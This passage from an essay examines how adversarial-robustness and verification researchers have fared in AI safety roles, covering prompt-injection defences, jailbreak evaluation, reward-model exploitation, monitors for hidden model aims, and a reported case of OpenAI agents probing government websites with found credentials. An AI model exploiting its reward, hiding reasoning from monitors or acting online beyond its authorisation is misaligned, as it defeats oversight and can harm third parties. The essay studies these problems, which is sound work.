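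L is the classifier's error, as before, R is the reward model's score, and φ is the language model's parameters. In both cases, an optimiser searches for whatever gets a high number from a fixed network. If the reward model gives confident nonsense too high a score, training will tend to produce confident nonsense, even though nobody intended harm.

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* rates several alignment methods by how easily the main model could exploit a helper model and how much incentive it would have to do so. It rates training on a learned reward as high risk, and training a model to imitate examples as low to medium risk because the model gains little by fooling anyone. The ratings are subjective, but the comparison is a good reason to count work on robust reward models as alignment work. Few of the people in the table have published much on robust reward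 models since they moved.

Madry's worst-case training carried over less well than worst-case testing. His method needs a search that reliably finds something close to the most damaging change, and no such search exists for language models. According to Rando and colleagues, developers instead train against attacks they already know about, or against artificial changes to the numbers inside the model. Training against known attacks can leave a model vulnerable to others. In 2017, Madry's group found that networks trained against a one-step attack failed against an attack that took several steps.

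### Guarantees and the problem of stating them

Certificates like Kolter's have mostly not carried over to language models. Rando and colleagues see "little hope" of building defences on principled foundations while nobody can define the attacker's goal or limit their choices. They say methods such as Kolter's certificates and Madry's training worked only because researchers understood those limits.

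Some researchers have responded by moving the guarantee from the model to the software around it. ARIA's gatekeeper is one example. Another is a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The software limits what the agent can do with untrusted text, so the model does not have to recognise the attack. Edoardo Debenedetti, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, wrote up this defence with Carlini, the ETH professor Florian Tramèr and others, according to his home page, *Edoardo Debenedetti*. Robustness and verification researchers both arrived at this approach after finding that they could not guarantee much about the model itself.

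The habit of writing specifications has spread furthest, though the specifications are now often written in ordinary language. Rando and colleagues describe a model that refuses every request, which is the chatbot equivalent of the program that always returns 0. Many tests would rate such a model perfectly safe, but it is useless to everyone. Checking usefulness is harder for a chatbot than for a program, because people use chatbots for an open-ended range of tasks.

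Companies also hire people who are not verification experts to specify how models should behave. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied philosophy and spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains the move and considers the objection that "do not take over the world" is easy to write down, and that the hard part is getting a model to obey any rules at all. He has some sympathy with this, but he thinks a model could cause a catastrophe while obeying its rules, as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Verification researchers would readily agree, though Carlsmith reached the point from philosophy.

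Machine-checked proof carried over to ordinary software, where AI now does most of the writing, but not to large models. Gross's compact proofs were an attempt to change that, but they still need a small model and a question with an exact answer.

### Publishing and keeping a distance from the developer

Open publication has weakened, though not everywhere. Carlini argued that no single organisation could solve the security problems of these models, but he accepts that companies keep their product work private. That work includes much of what outsiders need to know. Companies change their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model. Rando and colleagues regard this as one of the main reasons progress is hard to measure.

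University researchers had independence without having to plan for it. If Carlini broke a rival laboratory's defence, that laboratory could not stop him, delay him or edit the result. Inside a company, the same researcher tests colleagues' work, and the employer decides what happens next. Madry's team could only make recommendations. Kolter's committee has authority, but it relies on OpenAI for its information. Government institutes and outside evaluators avoid some of these problems but depend on companies for access.

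The loss of independence is more serious than the loss of certificates because it also makes the methods that did carry over less reliable. An adaptive test is informative only if the tester would have reported a break. The public can check a professor's incentives much more easily than an employee's, even if the employee is entirely honest.

### What robustness researchers think of their own record

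In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, Carlini offered his own field as a warning. He said he was probably one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment, but his field had produced more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in about ten years without solving the problem.

Carlini illustrated this with a defence that had appeared at a leading security conference that year. Its classifier was right on 92 per cent of ordinary pictures. When its designers attacked it, accuracy rose to 100 per cent on the pictures they used, although an attack should lower accuracy. The designers had an explanation for this. Carlini changed a single character in their code, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

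He then turned to the best work, to avoid judging the field by its failures. In 2020, accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs had been rising steadily, and extending the trend would have put it at about 90 per cent by 2024. It hardly improved in those four years, even though any five-year-old can do the task, the goal was clear, and there was a good automatic test for each attempt.

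Carlini expected language models to be harder than image classifiers. In his field, a program can calculate whether an attack succeeded and how to improve it slightly, but no such calculation exists for whether an answer really teaches someone to build a bomb. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, asked whether text might be easier to defend, since it offers fewer possible changes than an image. Carlini agreed that it might, but said nobody would be able to tell. He could judge a defence for image classifiers in two days, but did not think anyone could do the same for language models.

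The person whose skills seem to have transferred best still knows how to be suspicious of a defence, but he admits that he no longer has a quick, dependable way to confirm the suspicion. He could mainly offer alignment researchers advice, telling them to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples along the way. Gatekeepers and MONA's restrictions on planning are closer to this advice than most attempts to make a model itself resist every attack.

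He also argued that alignment researchers should think about attackers even if they only worry about accidents. If someone who is trying hard can't make a model fail, chance won't either. Let c(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average of c(x) ≤ maximum of c(x),

so a maximum of 0 would rule out accidents completely. But a 0 in testing may only mean that the search was poor, as it often did with Uesato's standing agent. A model with unwanted aims isn't behaving at random either, and may find failures that its testers missed.

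Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, make the case in more detail, examining six research areas and finding at least three new difficulties in each. One example is unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model. Researchers used to work on removing the influence of a single training picture, and they had exact solutions. Now they want to remove a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons while keeping its knowledge of virology. Nobody can say exactly where one subject ends and the other begins, or prove that a model no longer contains the knowledge once it stops producing it.

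Evaluation has also become less trustworthy. Many researchers use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If a company filters its model's answers with a network that resembles the judge, both will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the defence may get a nearly perfect score.

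### Has there been more progress than they allow?

Nobody outside the group seems to have published a full reply, but Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that progress should be slower now that researchers have left toy problems for real ones. Another is that safeguarding a language model is easier than defending an image classifier, because the safeguard only has to stop certain answers, whatever the question. Rando's group replies that people can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, and that deciding what the model must never produce remains hard.

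The most important objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of ordinary attempts, but say the worst case has barely improved, since most models still fail against a determined attacker. They also accept that added layers of defence have clearly protected users, but complain that these layers make proper testing harder.

Their distinction between the average and the worst case leaves out how much effort an attack takes. When the British institute compared two models' safeguards against biological misuse, its experts got past both, so the worst case was the same, but the newer model took them about 40 times as long. Security engineers judge locks and safes by how long they take to open, and it seems reasonable to call such an increase progress against misuse.

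Raising the time it takes to cause a failure from minutes to hours is much weaker progress for alignment than for safeguards. A company has to worry about thousands of impatient people, most of whom give up, but a misaligned model could keep trying for as long as it runs, and many copies could try at once. So the pessimists in robustness research may be too gloomy about safeguards but still right to warn alignment researchers.

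Their interests don't obviously explain their pessimism. People who build their reputations by breaking defences may enjoy finding them weak. But two of the four, including Carlini, work at Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if customers believed that safeguards worked. The talk and the paper are not independent, since Carlini took part in both.

Rando's group recommends separating two kinds of paper. Researchers who want to expose a real danger can demonstrate it without a precise definition of harm, but those who want to advance the science should choose a narrow, formally defined problem and measure progress on it properly. Wentworth would probably see this as another case of choosing problems because they are easier to study, not because they matter most. Rando's group would answer that researchers who can't solve the carefully defined problem have little chance with the vague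 one.

### Would these people have succeeded anyway?

The eight cases cannot show that training in robustness or verification causes good safety work, because nearly everyone in them was already prominent. If AI companies hired only the most talented 1 per cent of researchers from every field, and these people did well whatever they had studied, someone who looked only at the robustness researchers would see many successes and might wrongly credit their training. Detecting this mistake requires looking at equally talented people from other fields and at robustness researchers who never became famous.

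The cases also overlap, because some of these people have worked together. Carlini, Madry, Papernot and Goodfellow wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, with five others. The guide treats such tests as useful for more than security, because the gap between people and machines under attack also measures progress in machine learning. Carlini had also written a paper with Clark Barrett in 2017, and in 2026 he co-wrote the software proofs with Gross. If several of these people share a habit, they may have learned it from one another or from a small circle, so it would not count as eight separate confirmations.

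Companies and governments evidently don't regard this training as essential, since people without it hold comparable posts. Christiano, who sits on the same committee as Kolter, came from alignment research. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of the British institute, and Dalrymple and Ammann have led ARIA's programme without careers as verification academics. After Madry's reassignment, OpenAI gave his team to two executives who are not mainly known for robustness research.

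This comparison is also limited, because Christiano helped invent a standard training method and so was no more an average candidate than Kolter was. His case shows that someone can reach the post by another route, but not whether robustness training would have made him better at it. The comparison is more informative about the subject of the work. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI, which already had a robustness researcher as chair, added someone who had spent years thinking about models that undermine human control.

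Robustness researchers also developed the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke in 2020. Training in the field therefore doesn't guarantee the habit that people value in Carlini, and a company that hired by counting robustness papers could easily hire the wrong person.

A better study would follow everyone who finished a doctorate in robustness or verification in a given year, along with classmates of similar standing in other subjects, and have someone who did not know their backgrounds judge their later work on safety. No such study appears to exist, nor do basic figures on where these graduates go. Two examples from Zurich only suggest what such a study might find. Javier Rando gives an ETH email address on the 2025 paper but lists Anthropic as his affiliation, and Debenedetti was finishing his doctorate while working for a security start-up.

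### Florian Tramèr in Zurich

Tramèr's career comes close to showing what Carlini might have done without joining a company. The two have broken defences together for years. In 2022, after a doctorate at Stanford and a year at Google Brain, Tramèr became an assistant professor at ETH Zurich, where he runs a lab that studies the worst-case behaviour of language models, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*. His entry in a database of computer-science papers, *Florian Tramèr*, lists at least 121 papers between 2015 and 2025.

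One of his laboratory's projects, AgentDojo, addresses a problem that Rando and colleagues complain about. AgentDojo is a simulated environment where AI agents carry out tasks with tools while someone tries to inject instructions. Researchers can check directly whether an attack succeeded, for instance whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have, without needing another model's opinion. They can also measure whether the agent still does its proper job. Adding new tasks takes a lot of work, and the environment is still only a simulation. The laboratory, SPY Lab, says AgentDojo won first prize in a competition for safety benchmarks in May 2025.

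Tramèr has also co-written alignment work on whether models can disguise their reasoning from people who monitor it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Florian Tramer*, he argues that researchers should start working on existential threats before they appear, because AI systems can quickly go from nearly useless to widely used.

Much of what Carlini publishes could have come from a university, and some of it partly did, since he and Tramèr often write together. Unlike Tramèr, Carlini had early access to a model like Mythos through Anthropic, and colleagues there who would read his memo before its release. Tramèr can supervise students and publish without an AI company's permission. He isn't purely an academic, however, because he co-founded a start-up, Invariant Labs, in 2024, according to his CV.

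### Jacob Steinhardt and an outside laboratory

Jacob Steinhardt co-founded and runs a third kind of employer, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of advanced models. He is also an assistant professor at Berkeley. MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists adversarial robustness, interpretability and misalignment among his subjects. He co-wrote the 2021 paper on unsolved safety problems with Carlini and Hendrycks.

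Transluce introduced itself in October 2024, and six months later it published a study of truthfulness in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. By November 2026, its *Research* page listed 29 publications, mostly evaluations and attempts to train models to explain other models.

Its most consequential work may be its investigations of agents that had got loose on the internet. Agents had used a web-scanning service and a Portuguese web archive to send requests to other sites. For *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of both services, with Steinhardt as one of the two senior authors. They found crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack a site of the US Department of Education and the Canadian national archives, but no sign that agents had obtained private information from any government site. Other agents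 had used aggressive methods short of hacking on the sites of the White House and several federal departments and states.

OpenAI confirmed on 25 September that its agents had probed US government websites. According to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, the agents used login details found online to collect public census data. The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs* says the incidents reportedly happened without OpenAI's knowledge and were first revealed by Transluce's researchers.

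Kolter's committee could have demanded any record OpenAI had, but it couldn't ask about incidents OpenAI had not noticed. Transluce, which had no authority over OpenAI, found such incidents in public data. This is some evidence against the view that robustness experts do most good inside the companies. Little about Transluce's investigation required experience with adversarial examples, and several of the investigators came from other organisations. The willingness to look for problems and the freedom to publish them seem to have mattered more.

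*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan that draws more clearly on both older fields. Steinhardt wants to train a model to answer questions about other models, such as whether one has a hidden aim. The model would have to turn each question into something testable, produce examples that meet the test, and do this in a way people have good reason to trust. In alignment, these tasks resemble specification, the search for failures, and certification, respectively. Steinhardt published the plan with early experiments meant to test whether it will work.

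The plan also faces the helper problem. If a developer trains a model to satisfy Steinhardt's overseer, training will push the model toward the overseer's blind spots. A robustness researcher is likely to expect this, which is about as good an argument as these careers provide for moving such researchers into safety work. We don't yet know whether Steinhardt's team can prevent the problem.

### What universities and the public lose

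The most obvious loss when a professor moves to a company is teaching. A professor with ten doctoral students, each taking five years, produces two new researchers a year. Twenty years in a company could mean 40 fewer people trained by that professor, though many would have found another supervisor. The loss in these cases seems smaller than that. Carlini had no professorship to leave. Kolter and many of ARIA's recruits kept their university posts, which lets them keep teaching but leaves them less time for the other job. Madry, who led a group at MIT, is the clearest example of a professor whose main work moved to a company.

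Confidentiality affects everyone who joins a lab, even those who negotiate good terms. Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic requires approval only for public writing about his work there. He may write freely on everything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expected informal pressure from colleagues and a shortage of time, and said he would regard serious interference with his writing as a strong reason to leave. His terms are unusually clear, but like Carlini's, they were given to someone with a reputation and other options.

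He also worried that joining a company would change his beliefs, since people absorb the views of those around them. To guard against this, he published his main opinions before he joined, so that he and others could see whether they shifted. Robustness researchers' old papers allow a similar check. Anyone can compare what Carlini says about an Anthropic safeguard with how he used to assess other people's.

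Money is harder to deal with because AI companies pay partly in shares, so someone who advises delaying a product may be advising a cut in their own wealth. If they hold $2 million in shares, a delay that lowers the share price by 5 per cent costs them $100,000. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader asked why anyone who evaluates safety would accept shares. An Anthropic employee replied that the money had never seemed to affect their judgement, and that friendships and status were stronger influences. Another reader pointed out that people don't always notice what influences them, and the employee agreed that this was a fair concern.

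Carlsmith took the criticism seriously but decided to accept the shares for now, because he wanted to be able to give money away and valued security for himself and his family. He noted that paying safety staff less than other researchers would discourage people from choosing safety, so a better rule might be to pay them the same amount in cash. This would remove the direct conflict without requiring individuals to sacrifice much. It wouldn't help with conflicts like Kolter's stake in a testing firm, or with founders such as Gross and Barrett, whose companies gain if people believe software needs proofs.

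Safety researchers may also help a company build more dangerous systems. Madry did so directly when OpenAI moved him to work on reasoning, and others do so indirectly if their work makes a product easier to sell. Carlsmith considers the broader objection that AI companies do more harm than good by speeding up a race. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that one person can do good inside a harmful organisation, so the answer doesn't settle whether to join. Some people would rather work from outside to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith supports such restraint but thinks someone also has to learn how to make the systems safe, because a pause would only help if people used the time well.

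Two of Carlsmith's other concerns apply more strongly to famous academics. One is that so many safety researchers have gone to Anthropic that they may start to think alike, criticise the company less and leave other institutions short of people. He acknowledges this but joined anyway, because he thought he could do more there than elsewhere. The other is that the public may take a well-known researcher's arrival as a sign that a company is safe. Carlsmith tried to prevent that by writing that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company, including his new employer, has an adequate plan. Most researchers who change jobs publish nothing as specific, so the company can present their arrival as it likes.
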